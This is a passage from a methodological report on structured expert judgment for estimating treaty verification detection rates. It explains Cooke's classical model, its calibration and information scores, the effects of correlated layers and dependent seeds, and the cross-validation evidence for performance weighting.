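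*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) reports a more informative experiment, which used real forecasts. In April 2019, 96 people forecast whether three things would happen within 30 days: Theresa May calling an election, Coca-Cola's chief executive announcing a cannabis drink, and Rafael Nadal playing in a hard-court competition. Participants first gave the probability of each directly. They then estimated how likely success would have to be before the person would act, and how likely it really was. Three of the four rules for combining these two estimates produced more accurate forecasts than the direct question. The fourth rule assumed that people act whenever success is likely enough for them, and it did worse than the direct question because it nearly always yields 0% or 100%.

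That is mildly encouraging, but about half of the combined forecasts were still less accurate than answering 50% every time. Some of the improvement probably came from avoiding extreme forecasts. One of the three successful rules can't give a forecast below 27% or above 73%, whatever the participant says. Gomez and colleagues also found that the rules tended to help poor forecasters and harm the best ones, whom a panel of former inspectors and intelligence officers might well resemble. The experiment covered only three events and involved no governments hiding anything, so it can't settle the matter. A panel that derives an overall figure would therefore do well to publish the route-by-route rates beside it, so that readers who distrust the assumptions about the state's motives can substitute their own.

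### Layers that miss the same attempts

Several verification layers may cover the same route. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent", meaning that each could in principle verify compliance on its own. Their failures could still be correlated, and the effect on the combined detection probability is large enough to change a decision.

Suppose that, on one route, power monitoring on its own would catch 60 of 100 attempts, routine inspections 40, and whistleblowers 30. If the three layers fail independently, 40 attempts get past power monitoring, 24 of those get past inspections, and about 17 get past all three, so the combined detection rate is about 83%. Listner and colleagues combine inspection measures this way, multiplying the chances of escaping each one.

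But a state careful enough to evade the meter has probably prepared for the inspectors too. If inspections miss 85% of the 40 attempts that the meter missed, 34 remain. If whistleblowers fail to expose 90% of those, about 31 remain, and the combined detection rate is 69%. Nearly twice as many attempts escape as when the layers fail independently, even though each layer's separate rate can be the same in both cases. Separate rates of 60%, 40% and 30% are compatible with any combined rate from 60% to 100%.

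Overlap can also work in the verifier's favour. Hiding the training from a meter might require more staff, any of whom could talk, and then whistleblowers would expose more than 30% of the attempts that the meter missed. An analyst can't know the direction without asking, and the easiest way to ask is one layer at a time:

> If the power meter missed 100 attempts like the one described, in how many would inspectors find the training in time? If both the meter and the inspectors missed 100 such attempts, in how many would a whistleblower report the training in time?

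Answers of 15 and 10 would give the combined rate of 69%. Before answering, the experts should discuss why the meter missed these attempts. If it was mostly bad luck, the inspectors' usual rate is a reasonable guess, but if it was two years of preparation, their rate should be much lower. The engineers who understand the meter may know little about site visits, so they may have to describe the missed attempts to the former inspectors on the panel, who can then judge what inspectors would find on a visit.

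The expert's answers can also be checked against each other. Suppose the meter flags 60 of 100 attempts and misses 40. If inspectors catch 40 of the 100 attempts overall, but only 6 of those the meter missed, they must catch 34 of the 60 it flagged. An expert who finds that implausible has to revise at least one estimate.

This chain needs only one number per layer for each route, so a route with six layers needs six numbers. Describing the probability of every combination of hits and misses would take 63 numbers, and according to the National Research Council's chapter, experts typically cannot assess distributions with so many dimensions. They don't have to if the only question is whether at least one layer would raise the alarm.

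Repeated visits by the same inspectors, like successive power readings, aren't independent chances to detect a violation. *Evaluating late detection capability against diverse insider adversaries*, a paper on insider theft of nuclear material, uses two expert probabilities for each kind of thief and each detection activity to calculate how the chance of detection changes as the activity is repeated. A treaty panel could likewise ask for the chance that a first visit finds the violation, and the chance that a second does if the first found nothing. In the data-audit example, three audits caught 69% of faults because each had an independent 32% chance of catching a fault. If the second and third had each caught only 10% of the faults still undetected, the total would have been 45%.

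## How does Cooke's classical model score and weight experts?

Experts on a panel usually give different answers, even when a detection question is fully specified. Cooke's classical model weights each expert's answers by how well that expert did on a test. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out the method in 1991, and *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reports that 45 panels had used it, on subjects from volcanoes to leaking pipe flanges.

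Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every seed and target question. The analyst scores each expert's answers to the seed questions for calibration and information, then multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. The panel's answer to a target question is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

### The calibration score

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins: below the 5th percentile, from the 5th to the 50th, from the 50th to the 95th, and above the 95th. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, the true value falls into these bins with probabilities *p*₁ = 0.05, *p*₂ = 0.45, *p*₃ = 0.45 and *p*₄ = 0.05. Let *N* be the number of seeds, and *s*₁ to *s*₄ the shares of true values that actually fell into each bin. The gap between observed and expected shares is their relative entropy,

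*D* = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄),

where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty bin contributes zero. *D* is zero when the shares match exactly, and grows as they diverge.

The same gap is stronger evidence against an expert when it comes from more questions, so the test statistic is *T* = 2*ND*. If the expert is calibrated and the seeds are independent, *T* roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (three because the four shares must add up to 1). The calibration score *C* is the test's p-value, the probability that a chi-squared variable is at least as large as *T*. This is roughly the chance that a calibrated expert would do this badly or worse by bad luck.

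With 20 seeds and bin counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1, *D* is 0 and *C* is 1.0. With counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, the expert's 90% intervals missed half the true values. *D* is then 0.51, *T* is 20.4 and *C* is about 0.00014. Intervals that are too wide lower *C* much less. An expert whose intervals capture all 20 true values, with ten above the medians and ten below, still scores 0.24.

Ten seeds are a much weaker test than 20. With counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2, the intervals missed four of the ten true values, yet *T* is only 6.2 and *C* is about 0.10. The same proportions on 20 seeds would double *T* and reduce *C* to 0.006. Ten seeds also can't produce a perfect score, because that would require half a question in each outer bin. The best possible score is 0.83, and a score of 1.0 requires at least 20 seeds (Hanea and Nane, 2021, *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*).

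Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into the difference between two scores above 0.05, partly because the chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation with only ten seeds. They also describe two experts who give identical answers to ten seeds, except that four of the first expert's medians are exactly right. The first expert scores 0.39 and the second 0.83. A true value equal to the median counts as falling in the bin below it, so the exact hits leave the first expert with counts of 1, 6, 2 and 1 in the four bins. Detection seeds could easily cause such ties, since people like to answer in round percentages. An analyst can avoid most of them by choosing seeds whose true values are unrounded.

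*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) introduces a measure of accuracy to replace the approximate test. The measure doesn't depend on having many seeds because its distribution is known exactly.

### The information score

The second score measures how concentrated an expert's answers are. For each question the analyst chooses a range of possible values and a background distribution over it, usually a flat one. Let *r*₁ to *r*₄ be the fractions of the range's width that the expert's four bins take up. The information score for question *j* is

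*I*ⱼ = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*r*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*r*₃) + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄).

This assumes that the expert's probability is spread evenly within each bin, which adds as little as possible to what the expert said. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 5, 50 and 95 match the flat background and score zero. Percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15. Percentiles of 15, 17 and 75, another of Hanea and Nane's examples, span an interval three times as wide but also score about 1.15, because the expert has put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

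An expert's overall information score *I* is the average of *I*ⱼ over the seeds. It doesn't depend on the true values, except that they can stretch the range, so anyone can get a high score by giving narrow intervals. The model therefore never uses this score alone.

### From scores to weights

An expert's unnormalised weight is

*w* = *C* × *I* if *C* is at least α, and 0 otherwise,

where α is the cut-off. Dividing each expert's *w* by the panel's total makes the weights add up to 1.

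Calibration dominates this product because it varies far more than information does. Hanea and Nane found that information scores ranged from 0.25 to 3.81, a factor of about 15, among 322 experts in studies before 2006. Calibration scores can easily differ by a factor of thousands. The expert who scored 0.00014 would need an information score about 7,000 times as high to match the one who scored 1.0 on 20 seeds.

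Cooke and Goossens describe a study of Dutch office rents in which a risk analyst had the highest information score of the five experts, 1.54, compared with 0.86 for the best-calibrated portfolio manager. But the analyst's calibration score was 0.00006 and the manager's was 0.33, so the product of the two scores was about 3,000 times as large for the manager. The model's designers intended calibration to outweigh information in this way.

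### Two experts and one inspection question

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions and then this target question: "Of 100 attempts to run the specified undeclared training in a declared data centre, in how many would inspectors find it within 90 days?" The figures are invented, and the cut-off is low enough to include both experts.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each bin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
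| Calibration score *C* | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Average information score *I* | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| *C* × *I* | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 80% | 20% |
| Answer (5th, 50th, 95th percentiles) | 20, 40, 70 | 70, 80, 90 |

The analyst averages the probabilities, not the percentiles. A thinks there is a 95% chance that the number is below 70, and B thinks there is a 5% chance. The panel's probability is therefore 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05, or 77%. Repeating this at every value gives combined percentiles of 20, 48 and 87. (Averaging the percentiles themselves would give a much narrower interval, about 30 to 74, and hide the fact that the experts disagree.)

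Equal weighting would put the median at 70 instead of 48. Performance weighting lowers the panel's median by 22 points, based on B's intervals missing four true values and A's missing two. The formula treats A's calibration as eight times as good as B's, but both calibration scores are above 0.05, so on Hanea and Nane's advice the analyst shouldn't conclude that A is much better calibrated. With only ten seeds to score the experts on, the analyst should show a government both medians.

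The weights so far are *global*: each expert has the same weight on every question. *Item* weights replace the average *I* with the expert's information score on each question, which the analyst can calculate even when nobody knows the answer. On the inspection question, A scores 0.39 and B scores 1.19, so A's weight falls to 73% and the panel's median rises to about 52.

Item weights let experts reduce their own influence on questions they know less about by giving wider intervals. That would suit a treaty panel, where a hardware engineer may know a lot about power meters and little about site visits, provided the engineer's intervals widen on the less familiar questions. Cooke and Goossens report that analysts use global weights unless item weights perform markedly better. They also report that item weights seem to improve as experts get more training in probability, though they call this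 evidence anecdotal.

### Does honesty pay?

An expert who understood the formula might try to increase their weight by misreporting their beliefs. A scoring rule, which rewards a forecast according to what happens, is *strictly proper* if experts can maximise their expected reward only by stating their true beliefs. Some natural rules are not strictly proper. Suppose the reward equals the probability the expert gave to whatever happens. An expert who believes there is a 60% chance of an alarm expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 from reporting 60%, but 0.60 from reporting 100%.

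Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, proves that the classical model's weights are strictly proper asymptotically, which means that experts maximise their expected weight by stating their true beliefs once there are enough seeds. An expert who gives narrower intervals than they believe in expects more than 10% of true values to fall outside them, and so expects *D* to converge to a value above zero. As *N* grows, *T* = 2*ND* then grows without limit and *C* shrinks towards zero. An honest expert expects *C* to average about one half, however many seeds there are. Narrower intervals do raise *I*, but the proof assumes that *I* stays within fixed bounds, so the gain can't offset the fall in *C*.

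The proof guarantees nothing for a set of ten seeds. It also concerns average shares across all the seeds, so an expert whose intervals are too narrow on chips and too wide on inspections could still earn a good score because the errors cancel out. And it applies only to experts who regard the seeds as independent of each other.

### Choosing the cut-off

Cooke's guarantee requires a cut-off above zero but does not specify its value. In *Cooke's Classical Model*, de Nooy (2025) lists three common choices: a conventional threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01, a value low enough to include every expert, and an optimised value.

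To optimise the cut-off, the analyst sets α equal to each expert's calibration score in turn, drops everyone who scores lower, and pools the rest. Each pool is a distribution with its own percentiles for the seeds, so the analyst can score it like an expert and keep the pool with the highest *C* × *I*. Cooke calls each pool a "decision maker". With A and B, the only candidates are both experts together and A alone. If A alone scored higher, the panel's answer would be A's 20, 40 and 70.

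In 15 of Cooke and Goossens's 45 studies, the optimised pool was a single expert. In one of these, the office-rent study, the best-calibrated manager received all the weight and a second manager, with a respectable calibration score of 0.15, received none. A pool of the first manager and a third would have scored higher still. But the third had a calibration score of only 0.02, and a cut-off can't exclude the second manager while keeping someone with a lower calibration score. Cooke and Goossens accept this loss because freely optimised weights often fail to reflect how well each expert performed, and because experts could try to manipulate the weights.

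Cooke says that an expert with zero weight has not been rejected, because a smaller group already captures what that expert contributed. This may be true for the seed questions, but it is less reassuring for a target question, since the excluded expert may be the only former inspector on the panel. The answer is also fragile when only one expert receives any weight. When de Nooy removed experts one at a time from 49 studies, the calibration scores of the performance-weighted pools barely changed in studies with 21 or more experts but often changed a good deal in studies with fewer.

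An optimised cut-off may also be extremely low. In a 15-expert study of political violence, it was 0.000023. One expert received 98% of the weight despite a calibration score just under 0.001, because the others scored even lower.

### Answers between 0 and 100%

The information score depends on the range that the analyst chooses. By default, the range for a seed is the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, extended by 10% of its width at each end. The same rule applies to a target question, but without a true value to include. If the percentiles on a detection question run from 2 to 98, the default range is −7.6 to 107.6, and part of the panel's probability falls on impossible values below 0 or above 100.

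Hanea and Nane recommend fixing the range at 0 to 100 for percentages. Excalibur, the model's standard software, does not allow this, so the analyst has to correct the range outside the program. The choice of range affects the weights even when the experts' answers stay the same. In the example with A and B, the default range for the inspection question would be 13 to 97. Using it would lower A's information score from 0.39 to 0.27 and B's from 1.19 to 1.04, which would reduce A's item weight from 73% to 68%.

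The shape of the background also affects scores. Analysts usually switch from a flat background to a log-uniform one, which is flat on a logarithmic scale, when answers span more than about four orders of magnitude. False-alarm rates might span that much, since one expert could say once an hour and another once in several years. For detections out of 100, a flat background has the advantage of treating both ends of the range alike, so an expert gets the same score whether the question asks for detections or escapes. With a log-uniform background, the score would depend on which of the two the question asked for.

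Answers of exactly 0 or 100 cause a worse problem. An expert who doubts that inspectors would find anything may give 0 as the 5th percentile, which makes *r*₁ zero and the information score infinite. Hanea and Nane suggest asking the expert to reconsider in terms of frequencies and, if that fails, shifting the answer by a tiny amount such as 10⁻⁸. But on a scale from 0 to 100, a 5th percentile of 10⁻⁸ adds 1.00 to the information score, while a 5th percentile of 1 adds only 0.08. The difference of 0.92 is more than twice A's entire score on the inspection question. A fixed minimum such as 0.5 would be safer, if the analyst announces it before seeing any answers. Experts should also be free to use decimals, because someone whose median is 1 detection in 100 could otherwise give only 0 as the 5th percentile.

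### Seeds that share a cause

The calibration test treats the seeds as independent. But in the office-rent study, the 16 seeds were rents in four Dutch cities over four quarters, and a weak year for offices would have lowered all of them together. Only four of the 16 came out above the median of the equally weighted panel, so this may have happened. Seeds for a treaty panel could easily be correlated in the same way. If ten of them came from tests on one GPU that happened to be unusually easy to monitor, all ten detection rates would be higher than a well-informed expert had reason to expect.

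Cooke treats independence as something the client wants from experts, not as an assumption about how they think. An expert who would widen their intervals after seeing the first few answers is learning from the exercise, and the client would prefer an expert who doesn't need to. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows why this is too demanding. Even when an expert's uncertainty about each seed is exactly right, an unexpected change in a shared cause will push the true values away from the expert's estimates in the same direction. The score then counts the expert's one error about that cause ten times.

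Calleo derives what happens to the test. With dependent seeds and large *N*, *T* follows the distribution of

λ₁*z*₁² + λ₂*z*₂² + λ₃*z*₃²,

where the *z*'s are independent standard normal variables and the λ's measure how much the dependence inflates the random variation in the bin shares. If the seeds are independent, every λ is 1 and the sum is the ordinary chi-squared variable. If the seeds tend to move together, the λ's are larger, so calibrated experts get large values of *T* by chance more often than the standard test allows, and their scores are too low. The average of the three λ's is the *design effect*, δ, and the effective number of seeds is *N*/δ.

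The simplest correction replaces *N* with *N*/δ when calculating *T*. This is mathematically identical to "calibration power", a setting that the model's software has long offered without any statistical basis for choosing its value. A design effect of 2 would raise A's calibration score from 0.83 to 0.93 and B's from 0.10 to 0.37. A's weight would fall from 80% to 55%, B's would rise from 20% to 45%, and the panel's median on the inspection question would rise from 48 to 64.

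To estimate δ, the analyst records attributes of each seed, such as the quantity, region and period, and assumes that seeds that differ in more attributes are less correlated. Calleo then fits the strength of the correlation to the ranks of the true values within each expert's distributions. Ranks don't change if an expert is consistently too high or too confident, so those faults don't get counted as dependence. A more exact version of the correction simulates many sets of dependent seeds and counts how often a calibrated expert would do as badly as the real one did.

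In Calleo's simulations with 30 independent seeds, the standard test gave 5.2% of calibrated experts a score below 0.05, close to the expected 5%. Under the strongest dependence Calleo tried, the figure was 39% with 30 seeds and 68% with 100. The simulation-based correction reduced these to 11% and 9%. Extra seeds made the standard test worse because it assumes seeds are independent, and these mostly repeated information from the others.

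The correction also makes real faults harder to detect, because dependent seeds provide less information about an expert than independent ones. Suppose an expert's 90% intervals are only 65% as wide as they should be. With 30 independent seeds, the standard test detects the fault 65% of the time. When the seeds are fairly strongly dependent, even a test that uses the exact correlations detects it only 34% of the time. In the same simulations, the corrected weights produced forecasts that were about as accurate as the standard ones or slightly worse, so the reason to use them is to avoid overstating the evidence against an expert.

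Calleo also recalculated the results of 45 published studies with 453 experts. The standard method gave 75% of these experts a calibration score below 0.05, and assuming a design effect of 2 reduced that share to 53%. Weights were more stable because the best-calibrated expert in a study usually stayed the best, but a design effect of 1.25 still moved more than 5% of the total weight in 29% of the studies.

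For three of the studies Calleo estimated the dependence from the data:

| Study | Seeds | Effective seeds | Expert's calibration score, standard → corrected | Same expert's weight, standard → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 | 0.001 → 0.047 | 98% → 85% |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 | 0.015 → 0.079 | 14% → 22% |
| Oil and growth | 20 | 11 | 0.011 → 0.107 | 100% → 84% |

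These corrected figures are less certain than they look. When all the true values are higher than an expert predicted, we can't tell from the data whether the expert was biased or a shared cause pushed everything up. Calleo therefore has to cap how far the correlation may extend, and the estimate reached that cap in all three studies. Under other reasonable assumptions, the 21 seeds on political violence were equivalent to between 8 and 15 independent ones, and the score of the expert on terrorism fell back below 0.05. Most of these experts were still found to be poorly calibrated in every version of the analysis.

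A treaty panel can do more about dependence between seeds before the elicitation than afterwards. Recording the laboratory, chip model and date behind each seed takes very little effort and makes it possible to estimate the dependence. Adding more seeds from the same source helps only up to a point. By Calleo's calculation, if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent seeds.

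## Does weighting experts by test questions make panels more accurate?

In the inspection example, performance weighting lowered the panel's median from 70 detections in 100 to 48. That is an improvement only if experts who do well on seed questions also do better on other questions. Cooke and his collaborators have tested this on data from dozens of completed panels, and critics have reanalysed some of that data. Performance weighting usually makes panels more accurate, though by much less than the earliest comparisons suggested. Nearly all the tests use seed questions, not target questions.

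### Winning on the same seeds

The 45 panels in the Delft database had 521 experts, who supplied about 67,000 probability distributions. Cooke and Goossens compared performance weighting with equal weighting on the test questions, using a combined score (calibration times information), and performance weighting scored higher in 44 of the 45 studies. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) added 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. Performance weighting scored higher in 32 of them, and its score was typically 3.4 times that of equal weighting.

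These comparisons are *in-sample*, meaning that the analyst uses the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result. This nearly guarantees that the weighted panel will win, because the formula gives most weight to whoever did best on those questions, whether through skill or luck, and the analyst then picks the cut-off that maximises the panel's score on them. Suppose ten experts are all perfectly calibrated, so their calibration scores differ only by luck. If the scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest of the ten will average 0.91, but the same expert will average only 0.5 on new questions.

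Weighting experts by test questions beat equal weighting in 76 of 78 in-sample comparisons, but that is little evidence of how the weights would do on new questions. Colson and Cooke object that in-sample superiority is "not a foregone conclusion". They are strictly right, since no theorem rules out a loss and equal weighting won once in each collection.

### Holding some seeds back

The true answers to the target questions rarely become known, so analysts usually can't run the fairest test, which would be to score both panels on those questions. They use *cross-validation* instead. They split the seeds into a training set, which determines the weights, and a test set, on which they compare the two panels. They repeat this for many splits and average the scores. With ten seeds, for example, there are 45 ways to train on eight and test on two.

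If the training set is small, good and bad experts get similar scores, and the weights depend heavily on which questions are in it. In Colson and Cooke's data, the training set had to contain more than 70% of the seed questions before the weights consistently favoured the more accurate experts. But a large training set leaves few questions for the test, perhaps too few to show which panel is better calibrated. Colson and Cooke settled on putting 80% of the seed questions in the training set.

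With that split, performance weighting had the higher average score in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, there would be about a 1 in 1,000 chance of it scoring higher that often. But its score was typically only 1.4 times that of equal weighting, down from 3.4 times. The performance-weighted panels were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores were only about 75% as high. Colson and Cooke call this loss of calibration the "out-of-sample penalty". Results varied widely between studies. Performance weighting scored 7.5 times as high as equal weighting in a study of flight crews' errors, and less than half as high in one of surgical procedures.

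Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weighting outperformed equal weighting in 42. Its average calibration score on the held-out test questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. They consider this loss modest, because a perfectly calibrated expert averages about 0.5, and more than offset by the extra information performance weighting provides.

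Small test sets make trading calibration for informativeness look better than it is. Two questions can produce only five different calibration scores, from 0.007 to 0.94. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.56, while an expert whose 90% intervals miss half of the true values, equally often on each side, would average 0.26. Being twice as informative would therefore make up for nearly all of the second expert's overconfidence. On 20 questions, the overconfident expert's score would typically be thousands of times lower than the calibrated expert's. Small test sets affect both panels equally, as Colson and Cooke argue, but they also make calibration matter less relative to informativeness.

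If every test set had two questions and the misses fell evenly on both sides, an average of 0.54 would correspond to 90% intervals that miss about 12% of true values, and an average of 0.43 to intervals that miss about 25%. The actual miss rates may have been different, because some test sets were larger and badly placed medians also lower the score. At a 25% miss rate, the true detection rate would be below the panel's 5th percentile about one time in eight, instead of the intended one in twenty. A government that mainly fears overestimating its chance of catching a cheat might reasonably prefer the wider intervals of equal weighting.

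### Clemen's test and Cooke's reply

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, was the first to ask how the weights would perform out of sample. In 2008 he removed one seed at a time from 14 of the Delft studies, recalculated the weights and compared the panels' predictions for the missing seeds. Performance weighting did better in nine studies. If the two methods were equally good, it would do better in nine or more about one time in five, so the result was not significant. Lin and Cheng then applied the same procedure to more of the studies and found a significant advantage for performance weighting in a set of 28 but none in a set of 40. However, Colson and Cooke point out large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and those published for the same studies.

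Cooke replies that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weighting, because an expert who did badly on a seed gains weight when the analyst removes it, just before the panel has to predict it. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other 20%, and the analyst weights them by how probable they made the observed tosses. After five heads and five tails, the experts have equal weights and the panel gives heads a 50% chance. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The panel then has to predict the removed toss, and it gives tails only a 32% chance.

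This example is extreme because the tosses come out exactly even. After seven heads and three tails, removing one toss barely changes the panel's forecast. The same effect must occur when analysts hold back two out of ten seed questions, so it can't by itself explain why Clemen's result was weaker than Colson and Cooke's.

A simpler explanation is that 14 studies are too few to detect an advantage reliably. When Colson and Cooke combined their 33 studies with 40 older ones and averaged over training sets of all sizes, performance weighting did better in 54 of the 73 (74%). Even if that is the true rate, a sample of 14 would give a significant result only about half the time. Clemen's test is therefore weak evidence against performance weighting, but it did show that in-sample results were not enough to settle the question.

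### Skill or luck?

Equal weighting would be sensible if experts' scores differed only by luck. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, call this assumption the "random expert hypothesis" and test it with a method that Marti and colleagues developed. For each of 49 studies, they shuffle the experts' answers to each test question, using every answer once. A "scrambled expert" therefore has one randomly chosen panel member's answer to the first question, perhaps another's to the second, and so on. If some experts are better than others, shuffling mixes their answers with worse ones, and fewer scrambled experts than real ones score well.

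Cooke and colleagues made 1,000 scrambled panels for each of the 49 studies. Under the hypothesis that only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of the scrambled panels' averages in two or three studies. It did so in 20. The probability of results this extreme across all the studies under that hypothesis was a few in a trillion. Even so, the researchers estimate that rejecting the hypothesis for every study would be a mistake in about 22% of them.

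So most panels contain real differences between experts, at least within a single set of seed questions. The test can't show whether those differences come from skill or from errors about a cause shared by several questions, because shuffling breaks up both patterns.

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, raised the more practical objection that a panel has too few test questions to measure the differences between experts. According to Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Bolger and Rowe said that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Cooke (2015), in a reply also called *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, complained that they had ignored the extensive public data on experts' performance.

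Both sides have a point, because the number of test questions needed to tell experts apart depends on how much their calibration differs. Suppose an analyst asks each expert ten test questions and flags those whose 90% intervals contain six or fewer of the true values. The analyst would have about an 83% chance of flagging an expert whose intervals contain the true value half the time, and a 12% chance of flagging one whose intervals contain it 80% of the time. Ten questions can therefore identify very overconfident experts, but they can't reliably rank the others.

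Clemen thought the method probably needs more than ten seeds. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the number of seeds had no correlation with the advantage of performance weighting on held-out seeds, but the studies used only 7 to 17 seeds. In the random-expert test, real panels differed more clearly from scrambled ones when there were more seeds (a rank correlation of 0.40). A treaty panel that wants the equivalent of even ten independent seeds should plan for nearly twenty, going by Calleo's estimates for related seeds. That would be enough to exclude the worst experts, but not to justify giving one good expert three times the weight of another.

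### When weighting helps

The quality of the best expert predicts the gain from performance weighting better than the number of experts or seeds does. In the 49 studies, performance weighting's combined score on held-out seeds was typically twice that of equal weighting when one expert received all the weight, and 1.4 times when several experts shared it. Weighting can't help if no expert on the panel performs well. In one of the Delft studies, on how radioactive material moves through soil, the best of the four experts had a calibration score of 0.0001, and so did the panel under both weightings.

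Recent work with language models is consistent with this. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to panels of models. The weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they did not score best on every measure. Simple averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, and Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when the panel included unreliable ones.

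The weights can also depend heavily on which seeds the analyst uses. Cooke and colleagues describe a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds. There are 560 ways to train the weights on 13 seeds and hold back three, and eight of the experts received some weight in at least one of them. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which three seeds the analyst held back. Cross-validation averages over all these panels, so it supports performance weighting as a method but does not validate the particular weights a study uses. A treaty panel could repeat this exercise with its own seeds and report how much its detection estimate changes.

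### Judging by other yardsticks

Most of the wins so far are on the combined score, which the weights are designed to increase. Clemen suggested measuring how close the panel's median is to the truth instead, and others have scored each forecast separately and added up the results. Colson and Cooke reject both as ways of judging the method, arguing that it doesn't aim for an accurate median and that adding up separate scores can hide bad calibration. For example, someone who gives each toss of a coin a 50% chance of heads gets the same total score after 100 heads in a row as after 50 heads and 50 tails.

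This is a fair defence of the score's design, but a government will still want to know whether the median is any good. Cooke and colleagues compared medians across 570 seed questions, using the average of the experts' own medians as a benchmark. The benchmark's typical error was 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted panel and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted panel. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging whole distributions instead of medians. Weighting reduced the typical error by only about a further 12%, and the comparison appears to be in-sample. (They did leave out ten questions on which the performance-weighted median was exactly right, which counts slightly against performance weighting.)

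Out-of-sample evidence on medians also favors performance weighting. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues in which the true value was closer to the performance-weighted median in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions are far from independent, because they come from splitting the seed questions of just 62 studies in every possible way, but the direction is clear.

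In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues compared equal and performance weighting on several measures. Fifty-eight experts in eight groups had answered 13 questions about the future state of the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. Once the monitoring results came in, these served as the test questions. Compared with equal weighting, the optimised performance weights mainly narrowed the groups' intervals, raising the median information score from 1.14 to about 1.6. The median calibration score was 0.36 under both methods, and the combined 90% intervals typically captured 85% of true values. In some groups, the optimised weights produced best estimates that were less accurate than those of the median individual expert. These results are in-sample, which should favour performance weighting, because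 the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them.

### Discussion or weighting?

An analyst with limited time might do better to have the experts discuss their estimates than to weight them by test questions. Hanea, McBride and colleagues examined both options in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, using data from a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Over four years, 150 participants used the IDEA protocol to forecast 155 events, giving probabilities before and after discussion in groups of about ten.

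One of the years had enough data to calculate Cooke's weights for a group of the previous year's best forecasters. The weights improved the group's accuracy slightly, but the difference was not significant and the test was in-sample. Discussion looked more useful. Most participants who changed their forecasts moved them towards what happened, and those who commented more and shared more sources tended to be more accurate.

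But nobody in the tournament gave two forecasts without a discussion in between, so some or all of the improvement could have come from thinking again. The active participants may also have been better forecasters to begin with. Hanea and colleagues tested weighting under harder conditions than discussion, because they applied it to forecasters who had already been selected for past accuracy and had already talked. The evidence weakly suggests that discussion improves accuracy more than weighting does. A panel can use both if an analyst applies Cooke's weights to the estimates that experts give after a discussion.

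Past performance did have some value in the tournament. From the second year on, whenever the analysts formed a group of previous top performers, it beat the other groups that year. However, the one comparison that Hanea and colleagues report in detail was not statistically significant.

### From seeds to targets

Cooke and Goossens report that most of their studies took one to three person-months and would have taken somewhat less without seed questions. The method's supporters say that analysts need most of that time to write clear questions anyway. For a treaty between great powers, a few months of an analyst's work is trivial. Finding suitable seed questions is the harder problem. In a study of space debris, the analysts asked how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each of various past years. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers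 fluctuated. Their scores on those questions therefore revealed little about their ability to forecast debris.

Test questions are useful even for a panel that plans to weight its experts equally, because they can show that the equally weighted answer is unreliable. In seven of the 45 Delft studies, that answer had a calibration score of 0.05 or lower. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to equal weighting if its calibration is acceptable, so the dispute is smaller than their exchange with Bolger and Rowe suggests.

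Neither cross-validation nor the random-expert test shows that weighting improves the answers to target questions. Held-out seed questions come from the same analysts, field and session as the training seeds, so they are a much easier test than target questions. Skill on one kind of question doesn't always carry over to another. Cooke and Goossens cite evidence that experts' performance on general-knowledge questions doesn't predict their performance in their own field.

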